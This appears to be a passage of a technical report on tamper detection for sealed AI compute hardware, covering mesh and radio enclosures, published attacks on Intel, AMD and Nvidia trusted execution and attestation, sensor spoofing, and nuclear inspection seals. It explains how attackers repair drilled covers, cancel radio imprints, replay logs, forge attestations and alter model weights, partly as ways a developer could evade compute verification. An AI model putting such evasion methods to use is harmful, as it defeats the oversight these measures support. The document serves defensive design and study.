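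The device needs no battery because the secret is not in memory when the device is off. Drilling through the cover while it is off destroys part of the information needed to recover the secret, even without monitoring. Once the device is running, the secret is in memory, so the same electrodes must monitor the cover continuously. The circuit can measure all 128 differences in about 40 milliseconds, and it erases the secret if they change too much. Cutting the power does no lasting harm, so a saboteur gains little from it.

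### Drilling and repairing the cover

Immler and colleagues drilled into several covers. The simple check for broken tracks would have caught every unrepaired hole, so they disabled it to see how well the capacitance measurements alone would detect damage. A 0.3 mm hole changed 127 of the 128 symbols when drilled near the start of an electrode, but only 47 when drilled in the middle. They estimate that any hole of this size changes at least 23 symbols. An attacker who had obtained all the other readings would still have to guess about 80 bits, which is hardly practical.

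The attack is much more dangerous if the attacker repairs the damage. In one test, the group drilled a 5 mm hole, large enough to hold a probe over a chip, and reconnected the four severed electrodes with thin copper wire. After the repair, 18 symbols were still wrong, equivalent to about 62 bits. The group had made this attack easier than a real one by exposing the chip beforehand, leaving out the heatsink and making some of the repairs from inside before fitting the cover.

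In another test, they used their knowledge of a cover's values to choose the best place for a 0.3 mm hole, then repaired it. Only eight symbols were wrong afterwards. At about 3.5 bits each, that leaves some 200 million possibilities, which a computer could search quickly. A separate measurement of the total capacitances still revealed the damage in both tests. That measurement would raise an alarm in a working device, but wouldn't stop an attacker who had copied the readings and was reconstructing the secret on another computer.

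The group lacked the tools to try what they call a "Frankenstein" attack, in which someone patches the hole with a piece of another cover. They also assumed holes would be at least 0.3 mm wide. A small drill reaches only about 15 times its diameter, and the circuit board is 7.4 mm below the cover, so they expected an attacker to need a drill of about 0.5 mm. They dismissed lasers because laser holes taper. Garb's group think lasers can make holes narrower than 0.1 mm, although the shaft of a probe might not fit through.

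### When error correction helps the attacker

A code that repairs the effects of heat may also repair the effects of drilling. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and 60 °C and reported that a representative group of readings drifted by less than 130 units after correction for the average shift. Garb and colleagues analysed temperature data from the same study and found that most readings stayed within 700 units, but some moved by as much as 1,500. The stored offsets absorb only 250 units, so the code may have a lot to repair on a hot day, while on a mild day most of its capacity is free to repair an attacker's damage. Immler's group therefore expect a skilled attacker to work at the temperature at which the factory first measured the cover.

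One remedy is a code that corrects only small shifts in the readings, such as a shift to a neighbouring interval. This works if heat moves many readings a little and drilling moves some a lot. However, heat can also cause large shifts, and a careful repair can reduce the traces of drilling.

Garb's group instead adapted the wiretap code, which protects a message from an eavesdropper who receives it with more noise than the intended recipient does. Here the recipient is the intact device, whose readings contain ordinary noise and temperature drift. The eavesdropper is an attacker, whose readings contain the same noise plus the damage from drilling. The encoder mixes random symbols with the secret so that the intact device can still recover it, but the extra noise hides it from the attacker.

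In simulation, this gave 100 bits of security with a 306-bit PUF secret. An attacker would have to search about 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, far more than the 200 million left by the careful repair. But the figure depends on how much damage the model assumes. A repair that left less damage would give the attacker a clearer signal and weaken the protection.

### Radio waves in a closed case

A cover has to fit closely around the hardware it protects, which is difficult for a whole server. Anti-tamper radio needs only a metal case and a few antennas. One antenna sends a signal, another receives it, and the device compares the result with a reference from the day of sealing. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, model the response at frequency *f* and time *t* as

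$$H(f,t)=H_R(f)+\Delta H(f,t)+\Delta H^{T}(f,t)+N$$

*H<sub>R</sub>* is the reference response, Δ*H* is legitimate drift from causes such as heat, humidity or fans, Δ*H<sup>T</sup>* is the attacker's imprint, and *N* is receiver noise. The device measures only the total, so it can't directly separate the imprint from the drift.

Staat and colleagues measured the strength of the response at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. At each frequency *k*, they calculated its distance from the reference, recorded at time *t*₀:

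$$d_k=1-\frac{2\,|H_k(t)|\,|H_k(t_0)|}{|H_k(t)|^2+|H_k(t_0)|^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the strength hasn't changed. If the strength doubles, the distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and if it rises by 10%, the distance is about 0.005. Only the ratio between the two strengths matters, so weak frequencies count as much as strong ones. The device averages *d<sub>k</sub>* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. An imprint that changed only the timing of the waves would not affect this measure.

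In the first tests, a robot lowered needles through ready-made holes in the lid of an empty aluminium box. A needle 0.3 mm thick had almost no effect until it was about 10 mm deep, and then the distance rose roughly in proportion to the depth. The radio reliably detected even a 0.1 mm needle at a depth of 16 mm. Detection is poor near the walls because the field is weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of the metal (1 to 4 cm at these frequencies). Staat's group warn that an attacker might therefore be able to probe a circuit board near the bottom of a case from below.

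Their second target was a running server whose load alternated between idle and full. The group first recorded 300 readings without tampering and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over the next ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm at 117 positions. With a threshold that none of the untampered readings exceeded, the radio detected the needle at 114 to 116 of those positions. Radio chips that cost less than five dollars each detected it at 90 to 108.

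Those 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The group left out the other 53 of the 170 positions where the needle could enter, mostly because the antennas barely covered them. If the radio had missed the needle at all 53, its detection rate would have been about two thirds instead of 97 to 99%.

The holes were already drilled for the test, whereas a real attacker would have to drill them, which might set off the alarm. But an attacker might be harder to detect if he used a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which should disturb the radio waves less than solid metal. Staat and colleagues suggest testing such needles in future.

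### A reflecting surface with secret settings

The radio in the 2021 study used 7 GHz of bandwidth, much of which regulators have assigned to other users. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested whether a narrower band would be enough. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into a desktop computer at 250 positions. With the full 7 GHz, they detected it at every position, but with one 20 MHz band they missed it at 77.2%. A needle mostly affects a few narrow frequency ranges that vary with its position, so a single narrow band often doesn't include them.

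They then used a reflecting surface inside the computer to adjust the radio waves. The surface has 64 elements, each of which can reflect a wave unchanged or inverted. With 50 random settings in the same 20 MHz band, the miss rate varied from 36% to 70%. They then used a search algorithm to look for the setting that made the received signal as weak as possible, which required no knowledge of the attack. The resulting miss rate was near the lower end of the range for random settings.

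A weak signal helps because the waves arriving by different paths nearly cancel. Suppose two waves have strengths of 1.00 and −0.99, which add up to 0.01. A needle that changes the second strength to −0.98 doubles the total. If the waves had reinforced each other, the same change would have altered the total by only about half a per cent.

The surface can also reduce the effect of a fan. The algorithm looked for the setting at which the response fluctuated least while the fan was running. The group then compared this setting with random ones, first using the threshold they had chosen with the fan off and then a new one chosen with the fan on.

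| Surface setting | Fan off | Fan on, old threshold | Fan on, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | 0% false alarms, 23.8% missed | 83.4% false alarms, 6.9% missed | 0% false alarms, 77.0% missed |
| Optimised | 0% false alarms, 24.8% missed | 2.4% false alarms, 20.0% missed | 0% false alarms, 22.8% missed |

This is a large improvement with the fan on, but the radio still misses more than a fifth of the needles if it has to avoid false alarms. The same positions tend to be hard to monitor every time, so the misses are probably not independent, contrary to the assumption in the earlier calculation about opening many trays.

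The surface also helps against a more sophisticated attack. The developer could build a copy of the tray and measure the imprint Δ*H<sup>T</sup>* that his needle leaves. While inserting the needle into the real tray, he could then transmit a signal that adds −Δ*H<sup>T</sup>* to the response. This would cancel the imprint, leaving only the usual drift and noise. Shaygan Tabar's group calculated from their measurements that this attack would probably defeat a radio without the surface.

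With the surface, the imprint depends on the surface's current setting *c*, so the attacker needs to transmit −Δ*H<sup>T</sup>*(*f*, *t*, *c*). If he doesn't know *c*, he can guess it or transmit an average over many settings. The group found the average more effective, but it still hid the needle less than 10% of the time at the frequencies where the surface had the most effect. The test was demanding because the group assumed the attacker could feed his signal directly into the receiver.

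The device needs a reference measurement for each setting it uses. If it has references for 100 settings and chooses one at random for each reading, the chance of guessing ten settings in a row is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Security then depends on keeping the settings secret rather than on the inside of the case being impossible to copy. In the experiment, the equipment that controlled the surface was outside the computer. In the sealed tray, it would have to be inside, and software on the accelerators must not be able to read it.

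### Rotating modules and electrical echoes

Staat and colleagues mention a security module by Götte and Scheuermann that rotates constantly at more than 500 revolutions per minute. At 500 revolutions per minute, a point 10 cm from the axis moves at about 5 metres per second, with an acceleration 28 times that of gravity. An attacker can't simply hold a drill against the module, and an accelerometer on the rotating part can detect if it is stopped. The design seems practical for a small module that holds keys, but much less so for a whole server tray with its power cables and cooling.

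Staat's group also cite a proposal by Xu and others to monitor the impedance of the wires between a processor and its neighbouring chips. Impedance is a wire's opposition to a changing current, and a probe that touches the wire alters it. Part of any signal on the wire is then reflected, like an echo. If the impedance changes from *Z*₀ to *Z*, the reflected fraction is

$$\Gamma=\frac{Z-Z_0}{Z+Z_0}$$

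For example, a probe that lowers the impedance from 50 to 48 ohms reflects about 2% of the signal's voltage. This method might catch an attacker even if the radio did not detect his plastic needle, because he still has to connect his thin wire to something. A probe that picks up signals without touching the wire that carries them would probably be harder to detect.

### What zero misses can show

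The 2025 test with no misses in 250 trials sounds impressive, and one can calculate how much it would prove if the trials had been random. Suppose the detector misses needles at a fraction *p* of all positions. The chance that it misses none of 250 independent, randomly placed needles is

$$(1-p)^{250}$$

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So if the detector misses none of the 250 needles, we can be 95% confident that it would miss at most about 1.2% of random needles. But the 250 positions formed a grid on the lid of one computer, so the bound is only a rough guide, even for random needles.

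A detection rate averaged over random needle positions does not apply to an attacker who chooses the position. Suppose the radio cannot detect needles inserted through 1% of the lid. It would detect 99 out of 100 needles inserted at random, but a developer with a copy of the tray can look for the undetected area and use it every time. He can also choose the needle's material, its angle and the moment when the fans are fastest. The definition of a valid sensor requires δ to hold for every action in *A*, which an average over random positions does not guarantee.

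The geometry of the mesh gives a stronger result, because a wide enough hole breaks a track wherever the attacker drills. The set *A* in that argument includes holes at every position, but not holes narrower than 0.3 mm or holes that someone has repaired. A similar guarantee for radio would require a minimum field strength throughout the protected space and a calculation of how much a needle must disturb the field. Staat and colleagues hope that simulations can eventually predict which areas a radio covers.

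The false alarm rates are also uncertain, because both radio studies set the threshold so that no untampered reading in the test exceeded it. This guarantees a false alarm rate of zero in the test data but is little evidence of the rate in future readings. If future untampered readings behave like the past ones, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of 250 is 1 in 251. At one reading a minute, a tray would raise about six false alarms a day, and 10,000 trays would raise about 57,000, compared with 14 in the earlier example.

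Future readings may also differ from earlier ones. When Shaygan Tabar's group turned on the fan, the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 83%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an engineer would have to fix the threshold first and then collect about 3 million independent readings without an alarm. Ten thousand trays could produce that many readings in five hours, but the readings might not cover conditions such as a heatwave or a worn fan.

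## Published attacks on protected hardware and on sensors

The tests in the previous section measured how well an enclosure detects a needle. Other researchers take a finished product and look for any way to defeat it, including ways its designers never considered. In 2025, two teams attacked the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors this way, without having to open a chip.

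### Tapping the wires to the memory

A server processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. A trusted execution environment encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, because anyone with a probe could otherwise read it from the wires on the circuit board. Research teams built interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module, and used them in three attacks.

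| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Equipment cost | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 | redirects reads and writes |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | about $1,000 | records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | records encrypted data |

SGX and TDX are Intel's trusted execution environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the second of these. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang's group built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand instruments. They also needed control of the server's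 operating system, which a developer has in its own data centre.

All three attacks exploit the fact that the encryption is deterministic. If the processor writes data *m* to address *a*, the wires carry

$$C=E_K(a,m)$$

where *K* is a secret key. The same data at the same address always produces the same *C*. An eavesdropper can't read *m*, but he can tell when a value he has seen before comes back.

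That is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message, the processor picks a secret number and uses it to look up entries in a small table. If the table has 16 entries, each look-up that the eavesdropper recognises reveals 4 bits, so 64 look-ups reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows this number can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel processor by watching only one signature.

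Battering RAM also exploits the fact that nothing records when the processor wrote a value. Intel acknowledges that its encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". If the sealed tray kept its power log in such memory, the developer could replay an idle night's readings, as in the earlier example, and the processor would decrypt them without error. Chuang's group explain that the earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not use deterministic encryption. Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

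After an earlier attack by the Leuven team, Intel and AMD added software fixes that check the memory when the server starts. The new interposer passes these checks because it behaves normally at first. It "turns malicious" later at the flip of a switch, according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven adds that a maintenance worker or an intelligence agency with access to the circuit board could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Evidence of tampering would therefore have to come from the case around the board.

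### How a stolen key makes a false statement pass

The researchers behind WireTap say that the keys they extracted allow "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as The Hacker News (2025) reports. The reason is that a verifier can check only the mathematics of a signature:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,m,\,\sigma)=1$$

Here *pk* is the public key, *m* is the statement and σ is the signature. None of them depends on which machine signed the statement, so the check gives the same result for the real processor and for a laptop with a copy of the processor's key.

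In Intel's scheme, Intel certifies a key for each processor, and that key certifies a second key, which signs statements about the software that is running. Chuang and colleagues stole a processor's key from a machine that Intel's system listed as fully up to date. With it they could certify their own second key and sign any statement on any computer. The computer could then run other software while the agency received the correct fingerprint of the approved software, an answer to its latest challenge and an unbroken chain of certificates back to Intel.

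Nvidia's accelerators have their own attestation scheme, called Confidential Computing. Chuang's group defeated it without stealing a key from an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine attestation from an accelerator in another computer and presented it as their own. The main processor's attestation was supposed to guarantee that the accelerator was in the same machine, but the group could forge that attestation. They then ran AI workloads without any protection while passing Nvidia's check. In the same way, a developer could use an attestation from an idle accelerator elsewhere to answer questions about a busy one.

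One remedy is to accept only keys from processors that the verifier has registered. Some services that rely on trusted execution environments are already introducing such lists, according to Chuang and colleagues. A key stolen from another server would then be rejected, so the developer would have to extract the key from the processor inside the sealed tray. However, the developer could have done that before the inspectors sealed the tray, and the copied key would still work. The agency would do better to bring its own signing processor and guard it until the tray is sealed.

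### Attacks that need only software

A good enclosure should make it hard to fit an interposer, but it does not protect against two attacks from ETH Zurich that require only control of the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. AMD designed SEV-SNP to be safe even when an attacker controls the hypervisor. A separate security processor on the chip sets the encryption keys and the memory access rules.

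*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changed how the chip routes messages between its parts, which caused some of the security processor's writes to be lost. The security processor completed its setup even though the protections were not in place, so the attacker could read and alter the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) instead redirected the security processor's writes to settings that only it is allowed to change. This let the attacker forge attestations and put a protected virtual machine into debug mode. The attack succeeded every time on two recent generations of AMD server processor.

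In both cases, the false assumption was that data addressed to the memory goes to the memory. VRASED's proof similarly assumes that the processor's signals about memory access are correct. That assumption is fairly easy to check on a small microcontroller, but a server chip has far more parts that could make it false.

AMD accepted that SEV-SNP should prevent BreakFAST and issued a security advisory. The researchers reported the flaw in September 2025 and published it in May 2026, so for over seven months attestations could be forged without the public knowing it was possible. An agency that relies on these chips would have to decide what to do about the records it accepted during that time.

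Eclypsium, a security company in Portland, attacked a server platform made by Nvidia. According to a CNN report that Scripps News carried in 2026, certain security settings must be switched off for the attack to work. The attacker also generally needs network access to either the data processing unit, a chip that handles networking and storage for the server, or a small computer for managing the server remotely. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change the server's memory, including the weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. The attack takes less than a minute, and Eclypsium used it to make one model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and another tell a user with chest pain to stay at home.

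Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about everything in these scenarios and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts CNN consulted, agreed that the method was fundamentally the same as older attacks that access memory directly, and saw no reason to doubt the results. In separate work, Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, bypassed the start-up protection of Nvidia's BlueField-3 data processing unit. He installed software that loads before the unit's operating system and attacked the host server from there.

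These attacks take place between measurement and use. An attestation made when the model was loaded would still correctly describe what was loaded, even after someone had changed the weights in memory. The sealed tray would be safer if its instruments' only connection to the data processing unit were a narrow one for sending signed readings.

### What a threat model leaves to the buyer

A threat model is a vendor's list of the attacks that a product should withstand. In terms of the definition of a valid sensor, it is the vendor's set *A*. If the buyer faces a larger set, he has to deal with the difference himself:

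$$A_{\text{buyer}}\setminus A_{\text{vendor}}$$

Intel and AMD both treat interposer attacks as outside the protection their processors promise. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It added that some newer processors have an optional integrity mode that offers additional protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, confirms that this later attack affects three further generations of server processors and leaves the policy unchanged. According to Chuang's group, Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the encryption in existing processors. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD responded in the same way to a newer physical attack on DDR5 servers in September 2026 and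 said it planned no mitigations.

This policy is reasonable for most of their customers. A bank that rents a cloud server wants protection from hackers and other tenants, and it trusts the cloud company to secure the building. The policy doesn't suit a verification agreement, where the party that secures the building is the one that might cheat. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain services, which let anyone join with a server at home as long as it passes attestation.

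AMD responded similarly to two attacks on FPGAs, calling both outside the threat model. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the buyer defines by loading an encrypted configuration file, and an attacker who can read the file learns the circuit's design. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), a bulletin from February, reports that academics showed how to recover the contents of such files by observing the back of an older chip with optical instruments. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), a bulletin from September, describes how another researcher recovered part of a file from the same family of chips as the data crossed an internal connection. The second attack requires unrestricted access to the back of the silicon and the kind of equipment used in laboratories to analyse failed chips.

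The back of a chip is exposed because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light and protective meshes usually cover only the front. In a bulletin, AMD advises buyers at high risk to consider coatings and tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, but it doesn't specify how good the enclosure must be.

AMD has since announced a family of chips with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. This second piece senses attacks, and removing it stops the chip from starting. TechRadar reports that samples will be available in the second half of 2027, and nobody outside the company can test the protection until then. AMD warns that it covers only specified physical attacks and that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof".

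A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access, but the company released updates for it anyway in December 2025. Vendors can also exclude software attacks. AMD's *SNPeek* places known side channels, through which software can infer secrets from a program's activity, outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. An agency therefore has to compare the vendor's list of exclusions with its own, attack by attack.

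### Older attacks on certified devices

Certification can leave a similar gap. The IBM 4758, a predecessor of the processor with the four-layer mesh, was certified at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the security standard then in force. Banks used it to protect the keys of their cash-machine networks. Cambridge researchers Richard Clayton and Mike Bond extracted such keys without touching the mesh, as they explain in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* (2002).

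The weakness was in the software that accepted commands from the bank. Each command was permitted, but a particular combination released information about the keys. An insider with the right permissions needed ten minutes with the device, followed by a few days of calculation on a $995 circuit board. IBM corrected the software. The certificate remained accurate because it covered only the hardware and its basic firmware, not the banking software.

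Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, found a different weakness in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008). They studied two certified payment terminals common in British shops. Most of the tamper protection worked as intended, and opening the case in the wrong place would erase the keys. But the wire carrying data between the customer's card and the terminal was poorly protected, and the PIN travelled along it unencrypted. With a needle or a paper clip and a thin wire, an attacker briefly alone with the terminal could record card details and PINs. Ingenico, one of the manufacturers, replied that the method required specialist knowledge and would not work on a large scale.

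The sealed tray could easily have the same fault. If a designer puts the best mesh around the signing processor but runs an ordinary cable to the power meter, the developer will attack the cable. Drimer's group blamed poor integration of the physical, cryptographic and procedural protections, which testing each component separately would probably miss.

### Sensors that respond to the wrong thing

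Attackers can also interfere with the sensor itself, without touching the processor or the cable. Yan, Shin and colleagues formally model this as a signal entering one of the sensor's components. These attacks violate the assumption that a sensor responds only to the quantity it measures.

Attackers can use light or sound to make sensors give false readings. In *Light Commands* (2020), Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser of varying brightness at the microphones of voice-controlled devices, which registered the light as speech. This worked at distances of up to 110 metres. In *WALNUT* (2017), Timothy Trippel and colleagues used sound to attack accelerometers. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and a tone at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate, which the sensor reports as movement. They tested 20 models from five manufacturers and could distort the output of 75%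 of them and control the output of 65%. With a $5 speaker, they made a fitness tracker count thousands of false steps. A US government alert then listed the affected parts.

In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Yazhou Tu and colleagues used radio waves to shift the readings of temperature sensors, including the one that controls an incubator for newborn babies. The waves produced the kind of steady amplifier offset described earlier, without warming anything.

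The tray's metal case would block lasers and weaken radio waves, although cables can carry interference inside. The case would be less effective against sound. Tamper detection may rely on an accelerometer to detect whether someone has stopped a rotating security module, so the designers would have to test whether a loud tone could imitate the rotation.

PyCRA, a defence that Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, applies a challenge and response to the physical signal. It works for active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar does. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments. If there is no attack, the receiver should then detect nothing, so any signal it does detect must come from someone else. An attacker can't predict these pauses, and his equipment needs time to react to them. The group's tests included a magnetic sensor of the type that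 measures wheel speed for anti-lock brakes.

The defence depends on who is faster. Suppose the sensor switches off its transmitter and takes its next reading 100 microseconds later, because its own signal needs time to die away. An attacker who notices the silence and stops within 10 microseconds has been quiet for 90 microseconds by then, and the reading shows nothing suspicious. In general, he escapes if

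$$t_{\text{react}}<t_{\text{sample}}$$

where both times start when the transmitter switches off. Hocheol Shin and colleagues made this argument in *Sampling Race* (2016). They built PyCRA into a medical device that counts the drops in an infusion, and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The designer can sample faster, but so can the attacker, who needs to outpace only one model of sensor and can spend more on his equipment than the manufacturer spends on each unit.

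The random heater in the power-meter example doesn't have this weakness, because a faster meter is no better at separating the heater's variations from ordinary noise. PyCRA also can't protect an ordinary thermometer, because it transmits no signal that could be switched off.

### A valid signature on a false picture

In 2025, Nikon added a signing feature to its Z6III camera. It attached a cryptographic record to each photograph, using the C2PA industry standard, so that a newspaper could check where the picture came from. That September, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would also sign a picture it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode can combine an existing image file with a new exposure, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph. He obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated image.

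Horshack needed only the camera and did not steal a key, open the case or break the cryptography. The system relied on the false assumption that everything reaching the signing software comes from the camera's sensor. The tray would have the same problem if its processor signed any correctly formatted number, such as a test reading that a technician typed into a calibration menu. The signature check and every check after it would still succeed.

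Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. This also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs, since a signature alone can't distinguish them from false ones. An agency that discovered such a flaw in its trays might lose years of records. It could limit the loss by keeping independent evidence of the same quantity, such as the temperature of the cooling water, to check the old readings against.

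### What published attacks cannot measure

Researchers choose targets that look promising or famous and tend to publish when they succeed, so these cases don't show that most protected devices fail. Someone reading ten papers about ten broken products can't tell whether the teams examined twelve products or four hundred.

Published attacks can also understate the risk. A criminal or an intelligence service that finds a working attack has good reason to keep it secret, and a product may have no published attacks because nobody has studied it. The agency therefore can't use the literature to estimate a miss rate, but it can use it to remove assumptions from its design. After TEE.fail, for example, it should no longer assume that an up-to-date Intel processor protects its keys from someone who can reach the memory wires. This applies to every unit of the affected models, because they use the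 same encryption.

Records of actual use would be better evidence of how often protection fails, but they include only the failures that someone noticed. In 2006, Shell stopped accepting PINs at about 600 British petrol stations after criminals tampered with payment terminals and stole around £1 million. The fraud was discovered because money disappeared from people's accounts. If a developer secretly trained a model on accelerators it had declared idle, there would be no similar loss to alert anyone.

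## Seals, cameras and measuring devices in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have more experience than anyone else in leaving instruments in buildings controlled by the party they monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2024, it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

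IAEA inspectors spend little time at each site. The agency's *Nuclear Verification* lists 14,066 days in the field and 1,353 sites for 2022, an average of about ten days per site. For the rest of the year, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and other equipment that its inspectors leave in place.

### Seals and cameras

Anyone who opens a sealed lid or door should have to break the seal or leave some other trace. Inspectors seal nuclear material, critical plant equipment and the IAEA's own instruments. The IAEA regularly sends out about 275 inspectors, who verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, roughly a hundred each. Older figures from the American Nuclear Society show 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place, and 137 facilities that the IAEA monitored remotely.

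An ordinary seal sends no alarm, so how soon inspectors discover tampering depends on how often they visit. The IAEA estimates how long each state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. It classes routes that take two years or less as near-term and those that take five years or more as long-term. It checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively.

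The cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, according to IAEA (2016). This saves battery power and makes the pictures easier to review. Software picks out the ones that show movement, and inspectors compare them with what the operator has reported. Enrichment plants need short intervals, but storage areas can use longer ones because moving the material takes a crane. If a removal takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will capture it about six times. A two-minute removal, timed independently of the camera, would have only a one in five chance of appearing in a picture.

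If the camera signs each picture together with the time and a running number, the operator can't edit or drop one unnoticed. A false picture can still carry a valid signature, as in the Nikon case. Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) warn in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* that if an adversary controls the site, it could be hard to establish that surveillance data come from the right place and weren't recorded earlier.

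Remote transmission lets inspectors see a device's data before their next visit. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved its routine use at power reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It also approved a "dual containment and surveillance system" for a dry storage facility in Brazil, in which two independent devices monitor the same material. The second device helps only if the same method can't defeat both, as with the sensors discussed earlier.

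### After a seal or camera fails

Seals corrode and cameras break down, so a broken seal or a failed camera doesn't prove cheating. If one seal in a thousand broke by accident each year, inspectors who checked 27,900 seals would have about 28 accidental breaks to investigate. After either kind of failure, inspectors no longer know that nothing happened to the material since their last check. To restore that knowledge, they can count and measure the material again, provided the state lets them in.

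Negotiating access may take a long time. In the summer of 2021, sabotage destroyed IAEA cameras at Iran's Karaj facility. Iran did not agree to let the IAEA replace them until that December, after two trips by the agency's director, Rafael Grossi (Al-Monitor, *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site*, 2021).

Inspectors can't draw a conclusion without access. In January 2026 the IAEA wrote to Iran that it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material unless it received reports on the affected facilities and material and could verify them. Iran replied that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). The IAEA stopped all verification on the ground in February because of the military conflict. By June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, according to its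 Director General's statement to the board that month (IAEA, 2026).

A seal that someone has opened and closed again without a trace is worse than a broken one, because nobody starts an investigation. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of equipment for verifying nuclear warheads, assumes that a state can defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords undetected. This is a design assumption, not a measured failure rate, but it is sensible for an opponent with a nation's resources and unlimited private access to the equipment. If it is right, 27,900 intact seals are good evidence that no careless or poorly equipped cheat has tampered with them but weak evidence that no skilled one has, and a system that relies on seals alone has no other way to find out.

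### Two parties who must trust one device

Warhead inspection poses a problem that ordinary safeguards mostly avoid. The radiation from a warhead can reveal its design, which the warhead's owner (the host) wants to keep secret. An inspector therefore needs a device, called an information barrier, that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail".

The host has to be sure that the measuring device leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't altered it. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each makes the other harder. The host wants to take the device apart in private to look for a hidden transmitter, but that is also the best opportunity to install a hidden switch. The inspector wants to take the device home after the measurement and examine it, but by then it may contain secret data. *Vintage electronics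 for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that nearly thirty years of research had not produced a system that satisfied both sides.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, avoided most of this problem by measuring very little. Inspectors used simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They had to send their equipment 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. Vavrek and colleagues note that inspectors then did little more than check that the counters responded to a test source.

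One remedy is for both sides to design the device together. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed two prototypes and published the resulting circuit diagrams and software. Both sides then know what the device should contain, but they do not know whether a particular copy matches the published design.

Random selection helps with that. Suppose ten copies have spent a month with the host. The inspector draws one for the measurement and dismantles the other nine. If the host altered one copy, it ends up in use with a probability of one in ten. If he altered two or more, at least one of them is among the nine. Dismantling only one of the unused copies is cheaper but weaker. If the host altered *k* of the ten, he escapes with a probability of

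$$\frac{k}{10}\times\frac{10-k}{9}$$

which is highest, at about 28%, when he alters five. The host can draw copies of his own to search for transmitters. Since the dismantled copies have never measured a warhead, they contain no secrets.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a measurement that itself uses random selection. Neutrons pass through the warhead and leave bubbles in small detectors that contain no electronics. Before the measurement, the host privately loads each detector with the complement of the expected count. If 300 of 1,000 neutrons should get through at a certain spot, the host preloads 700 bubbles, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The total is the same at every other spot, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

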